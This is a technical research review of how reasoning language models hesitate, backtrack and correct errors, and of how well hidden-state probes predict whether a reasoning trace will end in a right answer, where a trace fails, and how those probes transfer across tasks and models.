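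This procedure finds features that promote or suppress the word "wait", rather than features that detect mistakes, because it doesn't take into account whether the preceding step was right. The promoting features were mostly active on words such as "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied, and some were active where the model restarted or finished its reasoning. More of the suppressing features were specific to the reasoning model, which suggests that the model also learned during its training when to leave out "wait".

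### What steering these features did

Troitskii and colleagues steered all 100 features, at ten strengths each, on one problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. One feature sent the model back to its initial approach, and another made it "remember" irrelevant things such as a news story. A third produced repeated statements that it didn't know something. A fourth led it to conclude, and reversing that feature's direction led it to try again. Many of the promoting features produced only strings of "wait".

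They then tested four features on 100 MATH problems where the model's original trace contained "wait", steering only the first 100 tokens. Without steering, the model got 81 percent right.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" in the ranking | Accuracy when steered | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppresses | 84% | +429 tokens (+28%) |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81% | +473 tokens (+39%) |
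| 25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +310 tokens (+21%) |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61% | +526 tokens (+45%) |

On 100 problems, changes of two or three points could easily be noise, but the 20-point fall is too large for that. All four features made the traces longer, including the three that suppress "wait", so a feature doesn't have to promote "wait" to lengthen the reasoning.

This test had no random direction for comparison, so the lengthening may be partly a general reaction to disturbance. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that adding random noise to the same model's hidden states made it write "wait" more often, while the text seemed to stay coherent.

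Naming features after the text that activates them is also risky. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 set-ups. Inserting a few words associated with each feature into ordinary text was enough to activate 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the set-up. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the figures were 77 and 59 percent on two sets of reasoning text. As a stricter test, they looked for ordinary text that activated a feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 remaining features they examined passed. These weren't Troitskii and colleagues' features, but a feature that is active on "wait" could equally be detecting the word rather than doubt.

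### What reasoning training adds

Part of the mechanism for backtracking exists before reasoning training. Ward and colleagues ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on traces written by R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They averaged the base model's hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked, then subtracted the average over the whole traces. Adding the resulting direction to the reasoning model's hidden states made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's didn't. The direction doesn't directly make "wait" more likely, so it may represent something more abstract that reasoning training connected to backtracking. It is also often active where no backtracking follows, so it is only one part of the mechanism.

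Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated what training had changed in the feedforward networks of another pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In each layer of the reasoning model, they put back the base model's feedforward network and trained a small adapter T to supply the difference:

base network(x) + T(x) ≈ reasoning model's network(x)

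Each adapter has 8,192 features, and a penalty leaves only one or two of them active for a typical token. The hybrid model wrote short solutions and almost never hesitated without the adapters. Adding them made its traces about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

Hu and colleagues traced one "Wait" back through the adapters. The model had correctly answered 70 to a 2025 AIME problem, and its most likely next token was "Wait". Features that directly promote hesitation words contributed most. These received input from "template" features, which are active on the formatting tokens around the user's question. Earlier uses of "wait" in the trace also made another more likely. The proposed answer contributed almost nothing, and no adapter feature appeared to check it or represent uncertainty. Other cases looked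 similar, including one in which the model seemed confused by a typing error in the prompt.

This doesn't rule out a check in the parts the base model already had, because the method doesn't label what those parts compute. Hu and colleagues also traced input from the text through those parts to the hesitation features. But in this example the model hesitated after a right answer, and there was no sign that anything about the answer had prompted the hesitation.

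They next used fixed rules to select two kinds of features. A feature counted as a hesitation feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, and as a template feature if it was active mainly at one formatting position. These rules gave 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, about 2.4 percent of the total.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
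|---|---|
| With all adapter features | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation or template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with only template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with only hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing the hesitation features cut the use of "wait" by about 70 percent, as expected from how Hu and colleagues chose them. It is more informative that the two groups of features together restored the habit in a model that had almost none, far more strongly than either group did alone. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

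Removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH, GPQA-Diamond and the 2023 AMC, but fell from 26 to 20 percent on the 2025 AIME. That exam has only 30 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain, though useful rechecking would matter most on the hardest problems. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in the original reasoning model, its responses also became shorter, and its accuracy fell slightly more.

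This seems to conflict with experiments by Hwang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, in which blocking hesitation words mostly lowered accuracy. The experiments differed in their models and problems, and also in how they intervened. Blocking a word doesn't change the hidden state that led to it, so the model has to continue with a less suitable word. Removing the features reduces much of the model's tendency to hesitate. Accuracy could then hold up because, as *First Try Matters* reports, most reflections only confirm an answer the model already has.

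### Correcting an error without writing "wait"

Producing a hesitation word and detecting an error are therefore partly separate functions, since the Countdown model checks its attempts without hesitating and Hu and colleagues' model hesitates with no visible check. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also correct an error without mentioning it. The researchers began a trace with a mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" and let the model finish. On GSM8K problems, three R1 distillations carried the error through to the end of the trace but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected the trace in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace much more often, in 42.7 percent of cases, and corrected only the answer in 20.1 percent.

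Phan and colleagues infer that the models silently detect the error. A model could also reach the right answer by redoing the calculation, without registering that the trace was wrong. To test this, the researchers hid the original question and still saw silent corrections, but a model could redo the sum from a line such as "3 + 4 = 6" alone. The models also rarely corrected their own mistakes this way. When an unaltered trace ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most about 11 percent of cases, judging by the paper's figures.

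Hesitation and self-checking overlap. Phan and colleagues took the average hidden state during final answers that silently corrected the preceding reasoning trace, and subtracted the average during normal final answers. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the token this difference promotes most is "Wait", and adding the difference to the hidden states made models somewhat better at finding errors in other solutions. Part of the link to "Wait" may come from the experimental set-up, because a corrected answer contradicts the trace before it, and words like "but" and "however" also rank high.

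Kou and colleagues offer a way to measure the two functions separately. Let H be the share of wrong steps after which a model writes "wait", and F the share of correct steps after which it does. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. A higher d′ means that the word distinguishes wrong steps from right ones better, and a lower c means that the model writes it more readily. Reinforcement learning raised both shares in OLMo-3. By these formulas, d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.30 and c fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model became both better at detecting the inserted errors and readier to write "wait". If c had fallen to zero with no change in d′, H and F would have been about 65 and 35 percent. "Wait" would have become more common in that case too, so a count of the word can't show whether detection has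 improved.

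## Which wrong traces a probe misses, and whether it can find the failing step

When a trace has probably gone wrong, the best response depends on why. Another attempt may well succeed if the model was unlucky, but it wastes computation if the problem is too hard for the model. If a single step ruined a promising trace, going back to just before that step and continuing from there may take less computation than starting over. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can tell these cases apart, using the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode.

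Each model attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them four times, with up to 16,000 tokens per trace. About 20 percent of the smaller model's 144,000 traces and 17 percent of the larger model's ended in a wrong answer.

### Three kinds of wrong trace

Subhnil and colleagues divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, with step 0 standing for the problem before any reasoning. They estimated the continuation value after step t, Vₜ, from 8 or 16 rollouts, at about 60 percent of the steps in each wrong trace. The best value still reachable at step t is then

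Bₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

where T is the last step. Here is an invented trace with four steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts that end right | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Best value still reachable | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, this trace is lost at step 3, the first step where the best reachable value is 0.1 or lower. Step 2 had already lowered the chance of success, but more than a third of the continuations from there still succeeded.

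Because the maximum is taken over later steps, a temporary setback doesn't count as a loss. If the rate had recovered to 0.25 at step 4 and then dropped to 0 at a fifth step, the best reachable value at step 3 would have been 0.25 and the failing step would have been step 5. A simpler rule from earlier work picks the first step with the lowest rate, which is step 4 in the table. The two rules chose the same step in only 15.4 percent of the smaller model's lost traces and 12.5 percent of the larger model's.

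| Failure type | Best reachable value | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or lower from step 0 | 56% | 53% |
| Lost trace (a "PIT" in the paper) | Above 0.1 at first, then 0.1 or lower | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | Above 0.1 at every step | 5% | 9% |

### How well the probe detects wrong answers

The main probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of two layers at one token per step. Subhnil and colleagues trained it to predict whether the final answer was correct, giving every step of a trace the same label. On new problems, its score at the last step had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one.

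They compared the correctness probe with a classifier that uses only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of the sentences. This classifier, built from many small decision trees, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Before running the tests, they decided that a probe would need to beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The correctness probe beat that baseline by only 0.035 and 0.036.

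This result depended on the choice of baseline. A logistic regression on the same eleven features scored 0.755 and 0.738, and the probe would have beaten it by the required margin for both models.

The hidden states seem to add information that the text classifier lacks. Giving the classifier the probe's score as a feature raised its AUROC by about 0.04. The probe also kept AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 after the researchers removed what trace length, rated difficulty, the source of the problem and two features of the answer could predict. However, rated difficulty may not fully capture how hard a problem is for the model.

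### Which wrong traces it misses

A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe's final score is 0.5 or higher.

| Failure type | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost trace | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe is therefore best at detecting the rarest kind of failure, in which the model might still have reached the right answer from the end of the trace.

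A probe can be well calibrated and still miss these traces because most traces are right. Suppose 170 of 1,000 traces are wrong. A probe scores 950 traces at 0.86, and 133 of those are wrong. It scores the other 50 at 0.26, and 37 of those are wrong. Each score equals the share of right answers in its group, so the ECE is zero, yet the probe misses 133 of the 170 wrong traces, or 78 percent. Calibration also doesn't restrict which wrong traces score high, so all 133 could be lost traces.

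A cutoff of 0.5 is lenient when more than 80 percent of traces are right, but that doesn't explain the difference between failure types, which also appears when scores are compared without a cutoff. A randomly chosen lost trace had a 0.67 probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen near miss for the smaller model, and a 0.76 probability for the larger one.

Some of that difference comes from other properties of the traces. The raw gap in miss rates between lost traces and near misses is 22 points for the 4B model and 35 for the 8B model. Controlling for length, answer position, difficulty and the best reachable value at step 0 shrinks the gap to 3.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 6.4) and 12.5 points (10.4 to 14.3). Only the 8B model's adjusted gap exceeds the 8 points that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. Most of the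 raw gap remains when comparing traces with similar best reachable values, so length, answer position and difficulty probably explain most of the reduction.

The remaining gap may arise because the probe partly detects whether the model has settled on an answer. The model may still be undecided at the end of a near miss, since a new continuation has a fair chance of giving the right answer. At the end of a lost trace, it may be committed to a wrong answer, since continuations almost never give the right one. Entropy has the same weakness. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not measure which failures the text classifier misses, so the pattern may not be specific to hidden states.

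### The same hidden states can give the opposite ranking

Another probe used the same hidden states but ranked the failures in the opposite order. Its labels were still the final grade for right traces, but for wrong traces they were the rollout rate at each step. The probability that this probe scored a lost trace higher than a near miss was only 0.36 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one.

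Training on this probe's labels would produce roughly that result. A near miss has a rollout rate above 0.1 at the last step checked, and a lost trace doesn't, so a probe fitted to these rates learns to score near misses higher. But this probe also had access to later steps when scoring earlier ones, weighted the steps differently and was trained on a different schedule, so the labels may not be the whole explanation. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was also about 0.025 lower. An operator who used a correctness probe's score to decide which failures to retry could therefore make opposite choices depending on which of two reasonable probes they used.

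The correctness probe missed capability gaps and lost traces about equally often, so Subhnil and colleagues built a separate classifier to distinguish them. It reads one finished wrong trace per problem through a transcoder, which approximates a feedforward network using many mostly inactive features. Its AUROC was 0.667 for the 4B model and 0.721 for the 8B model, compared with 0.618 and 0.666 for the best baseline that didn't use internal activations. The gains were 0.049 and 0.055, so only the 8B model met the 0.05 margin, and it did so narrowly. The same classifier applied directly to hidden states scored 0.580 and 0.646, below the baseline.

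Output probabilities may also help identify failures that another attempt can fix. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, compared a model's next-token probabilities on its failed attempts with those of the pretrained model it was built from, and sorted the failed problems into four clusters. Retrying solved 39.6 percent of the problems in one cluster and 65.1 percent in another. The clusters contain different mixes of models and tasks, which may account for part of the gap. The method was no better than a simple baseline at predicting which intervention would work best on an individual problem.

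### What outcome labels can teach, and what a prefix can determine

Subhnil and colleagues prove two results about what such probes could learn with unlimited data. The first is about probes trained on final answers. Suppose two equally common kinds of prefix, with continuation values of 0.9 and 0.3, produce identical hidden states at the layers the probe reads. The probe can't distinguish them, so it minimizes its loss by outputting 0.6 for both, the share of these traces that end in a right answer.

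In general, the best possible probe outputs the average continuation value of all prefixes with the same hidden states. If those states contain all the information relevant to the outcome, a probe can in principle learn the chance of success from every prefix using only one grade per trace, even though no label identifies where the trace went wrong.

The second result concerns the best value still reachable, which depends on text the model hasn't written yet. In the example trace, the continuation value after step 3 is 0.06. In most continuations, the value drops to 0 at step 4, so the best reachable value at step 3 is 0.06 and the trace is already lost. In a few, the model identifies its mistake and the value rises to 0.50 at step 4, before a new mistake leads to a wrong answer. The best reachable value at step 3 is then 0.50, and the trace is not yet lost. Both kinds of trace have the same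 text up to step 3, so a probe that reads only that text can't be right about both, whatever labels it was trained on.

A probe could still estimate the average over possible futures. The limit disappears when the best reachable value doesn't vary between those futures, for example if every later prefix keeps the same value until the model samples its final answer. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much the best reachable value varies, so they don't use this result to explain why their probes failed to find the failing step. It also couldn't explain the failure of their main probe for that task, because that probe reads the finished trace.

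### Looking for the failing step

Failing steps tend to come late. The median position is 70 percent of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75 percent for the larger one. A rule that knows only the length of the trace can therefore do quite well. For a trace with L steps, it predicts

failing step = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With 21 steps and f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled failing step, so any failing step from 13 to 17 would count.

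The researchers trained the pointer probe directly on failing steps. It reads every step of the finished trace and picks the one most likely to be the failing step. They tested it only on the 4B model. For the 8B model, they tested a value probe, which predicts the rollout rate at each step and then applies the definition of the failing step to those predictions.

| Test | Lost traces | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits | Runs in which the probe won |
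|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, 4B, separate set of rollouts | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Value probe, 8B | 2,805 to 2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The differences for the smaller model are small enough to be noise, so the pointer probe may be as good as the length rule, but there is no evidence that it is better. The value probe was clearly worse. Its average absolute error was also larger than that from always predicting zero, although this comparison is somewhat unfair because the probe's loss trains it to predict averages, while predicting the median minimises absolute error, and the median is close to zero when most rates are low.

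The pointer probe doesn't just reproduce the length rule. On about a third of the traces in each run, one was right and the other wrong, and each was the right one about half the time. Together with their hit rates, this implies that at least one was right on roughly 64 percent of the traces, though nobody knows in advance which one to trust. The average of five pointer probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points (0.2 to 5.0) under one way of weighting the training loss and by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) under another. The hidden states may therefore contain a little more information about the failing step than the trace's length does.

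The correctness probe's score hardly changes at the failing step, where the right answer goes out of reach, so an operator watching the score would miss it. In the 8B model's traces, the score was 0.035 lower at the failing step than at other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the difference from steps in a similar position was indistinguishable from zero.

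Commitment seems easier to locate than the failing step. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to find their commitment boundary and report that it usually fired soon after the true boundary. The difference makes sense because commitment concerns the answer the model currently favours, whereas the failing step depends on which answer is right and on how continuations the model never wrote would turn out.

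Rollouts can locate the failing step, but they take much more computation than probes. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that checks every second step and then narrows the interval. It came within two steps of the labelled failing step in 80.4 percent of cases and needed rollouts from an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. With at least four rollouts per prefix, that averages at least 26 extra continuations per trace. The search used the same rollouts that defined the labels, so its score isn't comparable with the probes' hit rates.

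### Errors in the readings and the labels

An error in extracting the hidden states may have weakened the probes. The researchers meant to read the last token of each step, but the stored positions were off by up to 512 tokens. For about half of the traces, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

They think noise in the labels matters more. If a prefix has a true continuation value of 0.2, eight independent rollouts from it will all fail about 17 percent of the time, and four will all fail about 41 percent, making the prefix look unrecoverable when it isn't. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about training on such rates, and recommends treating them as counts of successes in a known number of trials instead of exact probabilities. Subhnil and colleagues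 had two sets of rollouts for 815 of the smaller model's lost traces, and the two sets gave different failure types for 84 of them. No one knows how high a perfect predictor would score against labels this noisy.

Intermediate success rates are also common, which makes any threshold harder to apply. Bulut took 148 cases in which one to three of four attempts had succeeded and doubled the number of attempts to eight. In 55 of these cases, three to five attempts succeeded, so the model's chance of success was probably not close to zero or one.

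The limit on rollout length may have distorted the labels as well. Each rollout stopped after 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to 16,000. Bulut found that Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, could usually solve 45 percent of problems from scratch with 4,096 tokens and 79 percent with 8,192, excluding problems it solved almost immediately. Another small model, Gemma-4 E4B, stayed at 10 to 12 percent. If Qwen3 is more like Ministral-3, some of its "capability gaps" are problems that needed longer rollouts.

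This limit could also make failing steps look later than they are. Suppose a trace is sound for its first 3,000 tokens, then goes wrong, and would have needed another 6,000 tokens from that point to reach the right answer. Every rollout from the sound part would run out of tokens, and the trace would count as a capability gap instead of an early loss. A trace that goes wrong near the end is less affected, because the rollouts need fewer tokens to finish. The labelling would therefore partly create the pattern that helps the length rule.

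All these results come from two sizes of one model family on hard math problems, so other models may go wrong at different points in their traces or show the failure more clearly.

### Other meanings of "the failing step"

A trace often becomes unrecoverable at a different step from the one that contains its first mistake. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had Gemini 3 Pro mark invalid paragraphs in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition problems, and people checked its labels. More than 85 percent of the errors began in the first 30 percent of the trace, far earlier than the failing steps in Qwen3's traces. Wrong traces often continued long after the error, which makes the error's relative position earlier. A model can also correct an early mistake while it is still writing.

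Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from just before the error. In a little over 20 percent of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, every continuation failed, even though the reasoning up to that point was valid. By the rollout definition, many of those traces would already have been unrecoverable before the error, some of them from the start.

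Probes for the first wrong step have had mixed results. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, trained a small network to find that step from the hidden states of a finished solution. It identified the step correctly in 92.9 percent of cases on PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions with a label for each step, compared with 68.8 percent for a linear probe. On ProcessBench, another such set, it was correct in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with 46.3 percent for token entropy. They did not test a rule based on length or position, which might do well on some datasets, particularly if first errors tend to fall in similar places.

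When repairing a trace, the most useful step to find may be the one from which a fresh continuation is most likely to succeed, rather than the first mistake or the point of no return. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed trace. The reasoning model then continued from the cut after a new user message telling it to "resolve this concisely". The learned cuts worked better than random cuts or starting again, averaged over four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems. But the network reads hidden states from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model that processes the text, so its success doesn't show that the reasoning model's own states identify the best place to cut. Jeon and colleagues also didn't compare the learned cuts with cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length.

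## How well the signals carry over to other tasks and models

Researchers usually test a probe on new problems from the same dataset and model it was trained on. An operator's problems will rarely match the training data that closely. They may be harder, or come from a different dataset in the same subject or from another subject entirely, and the operator may also switch models. After such a change, a probe can still rank answers well by how likely they are to be right while giving probabilities that are badly wrong.

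### Why ranking can survive when calibration fails

R1-Distill-Llama-8B gets about 77 percent of its intermediate answers right on MATH but only about 12 percent on the 2025 AIME. If a probe that is well calibrated on MATH gives right answers the same spread of scores on both datasets, and does the same for wrong answers, its AUROC will be the same on both, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

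The scores are far too high for AIME, though. If p is the probe's score, Bayes' rule gives

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × (0.12/0.88) ÷ (0.77/0.23)

This divides the odds by about 25, so a score of 0.9 should fall to 0.27. Every score falls, but their order stays the same. The correction requires subtracting about 3.2 from every raw score w·h + b, which temperature scaling can't do because it multiplies raw scores by a constant. Refitting b would work, but it requires labelled answers from the new dataset, or at least a good estimate of how many are right.

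Real changes of dataset are messier, because harder problems also produce longer and more hesitant traces.

### From one dataset to another

Zhang and colleagues applied their probes for GSM8K, MATH and the KnowLogic puzzles to the other datasets without retraining. The ranges in the table cover the four other distilled models and QwQ-32B.

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC, Llama-8B | ECE, Llama-8B | AUROC, other five | ECE, other five |
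|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MATH | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.74–0.90 | 0.04–0.14 |
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.55–0.89 | 0.03–0.22 |
| GSM8K → AIME | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.71–0.98 | 0.14–0.23 |
| MATH → AIME | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.73–0.97 | 0.07–0.18 |
| GSM8K → KnowLogic | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.06–0.29 |
| MATH → KnowLogic | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.11–0.20 |
| KnowLogic → GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.61–0.84 | 0.07–0.36 |
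| KnowLogic → MATH | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.05–0.34 |
| KnowLogic → AIME | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.68–0.91 | 0.05–0.22 |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH for five of the six models, with AUROCs of at least 0.80 and ECEs of at most 0.10 in both directions. The exception is QwQ-32B, whose MATH probe had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K and whose logic probe had 0.61. Since both probes did poorly, the cause may be this model's GSM8K answers more than either probe.

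On AIME, the Llama model's transferred probes still rank answers fairly well, but their ECEs rise to between 0.25 and 0.31. A probe's ECE is at least as large as the gap between its average score and the share of right answers. The MATH probe's average score on AIME was therefore at most 0.40 (the 0.12 share of right answers plus the ECE of 0.28), compared with roughly 0.7 on MATH, so its scores did fall, but not enough to match the model's lower accuracy on AIME.

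Results from the other models suggest that a model's success rate affects how well the probes are calibrated. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 15 percent of AIME answers were right for the smallest Qwen distillation, 31 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one, 42 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 53 percent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 58 percent for QwQ. As the success rate increases across these models, the MATH probes' ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.07, never rising from one model to the next. The GSM8K probes show no such pattern, so success rates can't be the whole explanation. The AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 on AIME come from only 104 answers.

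An ECE near 0.3 would make a fixed confidence threshold unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping on MATH by ending a trace once the probe's score passed 0.85. If scores near that threshold were 0.3 too high on AIME, the model would stop on answers with a 55 percent chance of being right. If only the success rate had changed, the chance would be 19 percent. The ECE is an average over all scores, so it can't be used to tell which figure is closer. The probe's ranking of answers mostly carries over, so a higher threshold might still work, but the operator would need labelled AIME answers to find it.

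A probe's scores can also be too low on a new task. The smallest Qwen model's logic probe was trained on answers that were right 21 percent of the time. On GSM8K, where about 64 percent of the model's training answers were right, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36. A threshold of 0.85 would probably almost never stop that model early, so the operator would save almost nothing.

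For the Llama model, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.63 on logic puzzles, close to the 0.67 of the probe trained on the puzzles themselves. Another probe trained on mathematics scored 0.56. In the other direction, the logic probe scored 0.10 below the MATH probe on MATH. On AIME, the logic probe scored 0.81 and the probe trained on older AIME exams scored 0.80, but with about 40 right answers in the test, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

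A probe that mostly detects problem difficulty could carry over well between GSM8K and MATH, because both contain easier and harder problems. A good transfer score therefore doesn't show that a probe detects a general sign of correctness.

### Transfer with other kinds of probe

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found much weaker transfer within mathematics. They trained pooled probes on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from other models, and used them to predict whether seven reasoning models would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. At 0.31, a probe scores wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Grading accounts for part of the poor result on GSM8K, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B often gave its answers in a format that the exact-match grader rejected. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on each model's own traces, which may be why those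 probes transferred better.

The classifier that uses the path of a probe's outputs transferred better from GSM8K to MATH than from MATH to GSM8K. When fitted on MATH and tested on GSM8K, it scored 18.7 AUROC points lower than a classifier fitted on GSM8K. The drop in the other direction was 3.3 points. For the five Qwen and Llama models, the transferred classifier was no better than the pooled probe in either direction. For the two Gemma models, AUROC on GSM8K rose by 24.3 and 56.6 points. A gain of 56.6 points is possible only if the original AUROC was below 0.44, so some of it could come from reversing how the scores are interpreted.

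Performance dropped less when only the topic changed within one dataset. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the classifier on six of MATH's seven subject categories and tested it on the seventh. It beat the pooled probe in 38 of 49 combinations of model and category, by 6.3 points on average. Their classifiers also scored close to their best using only the first 5 percent of the trace, which suggests that much of the signal concerns the problem.

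Other signals also depend on the kind of task. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia questions worked less well on mathematics, and Boppana and colleagues' probes for the model's choice became less accurate when moved from MMLU to GPQA. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-4B's token-to-token changes on GPQA-Diamond were larger with its thinking mode off than on. The paper's explanation is that recalling facts and comparing options dilute the signal in a long trace. If so, a cutoff chosen on calculation problems would be wrong for science questions.

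### Comparing one model with another

A linear probe can't simply be reused on another model. Its weights apply to particular entries of one model's hidden state, and there is no reason to expect the same entries in another model to represent the same things. Closely related models may share some directions, since Ward and colleagues found a direction in a base model's hidden states that made its reasoning version backtrack. But the comparisons below use a new probe for each model, so they don't test whether a correctness probe works on a model other than its own.

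Six of the nine models that Yuan and colleagues tested come from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Qwen2.5 model | Training problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated on 100 problems | AUROC, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| 3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| 7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| 14B | 65% | 0.762 | not given |
| 32B | 53% | 0.956 | not given |
| 72B | 33% | 0.977 | not given |

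The cross-validated scores dip at 7 and 14 billion parameters and then recover. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors, which are harder to separate, and that larger models represent their errors more cleanly. But the 7 and 14 billion parameter models also solved the most problems, so the 512-token limit may have left the probe with fewer easy failures to detect.

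Most of the difference among the smaller models disappears on new problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored far higher than the 7-billion-parameter model in cross-validation, but slightly lower on new problems. The 3-billion-parameter model therefore looks like the exception. The recovery at larger sizes remains unconfirmed because there are no scores on new problems for the three largest models.

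Zhang and colleagues' comparison is more useful for reasoning models, though it too mixes the quality of the probe with the model's success rate. On MATH, the probe's accuracy rose from 84 to 87 to 89 percent across the Qwen distillations with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, was 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85. For the Llama distillations, macro F1 rose from 0.75 at 8 billion parameters to 0.83 at 70 billion. The smallest Qwen model matched the largest Llama model on macro F1, so size alone doesn't predict how well a probe will work.

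The signal also appears in a looped model, which runs each token through the same layers more than once. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examines 412 responses that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe of the model's internal states at that point predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, and the probe did not beat every predictor that read the visible text. Some signal did remain when comparing two answers to the same question.

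### Code, planning and general knowledge

Success is easy to define for code because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the question alone to predict whether at least one of five programs from a model would solve a problem from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. They split the collection by each model's release date to limit the effect of memorised solutions.

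For two Qwen2.5-Coder models, which aren't reasoning models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, against 0.86 and 0.84 for a classifier based on the question's words. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe scored 0.81 and the word-based classifier 0.83. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scored 0.67 to 0.71 depending on reasoning effort, and beat the word-based classifier by 0.05 at low effort and 0.03 at medium. So the hidden state adds little for the reasoning models here, at least before they start writing. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a mathematics probe works on code.

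*Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level probes on mathematics, planning and general-knowledge questions. The probes matched or beat process reward models (language models trained to grade steps) up to 810 times their size. These results show that the method can work in several subjects, but not how much worse a probe does when it is trained on one subject and used on another.

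### Long agent tasks

A coding agent may spend dozens of steps reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 agent runs with two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The tasks, from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, required changes to real software projects. Linear probes predicted whether the code at a given moment passed its tests, with AUROCs of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna.

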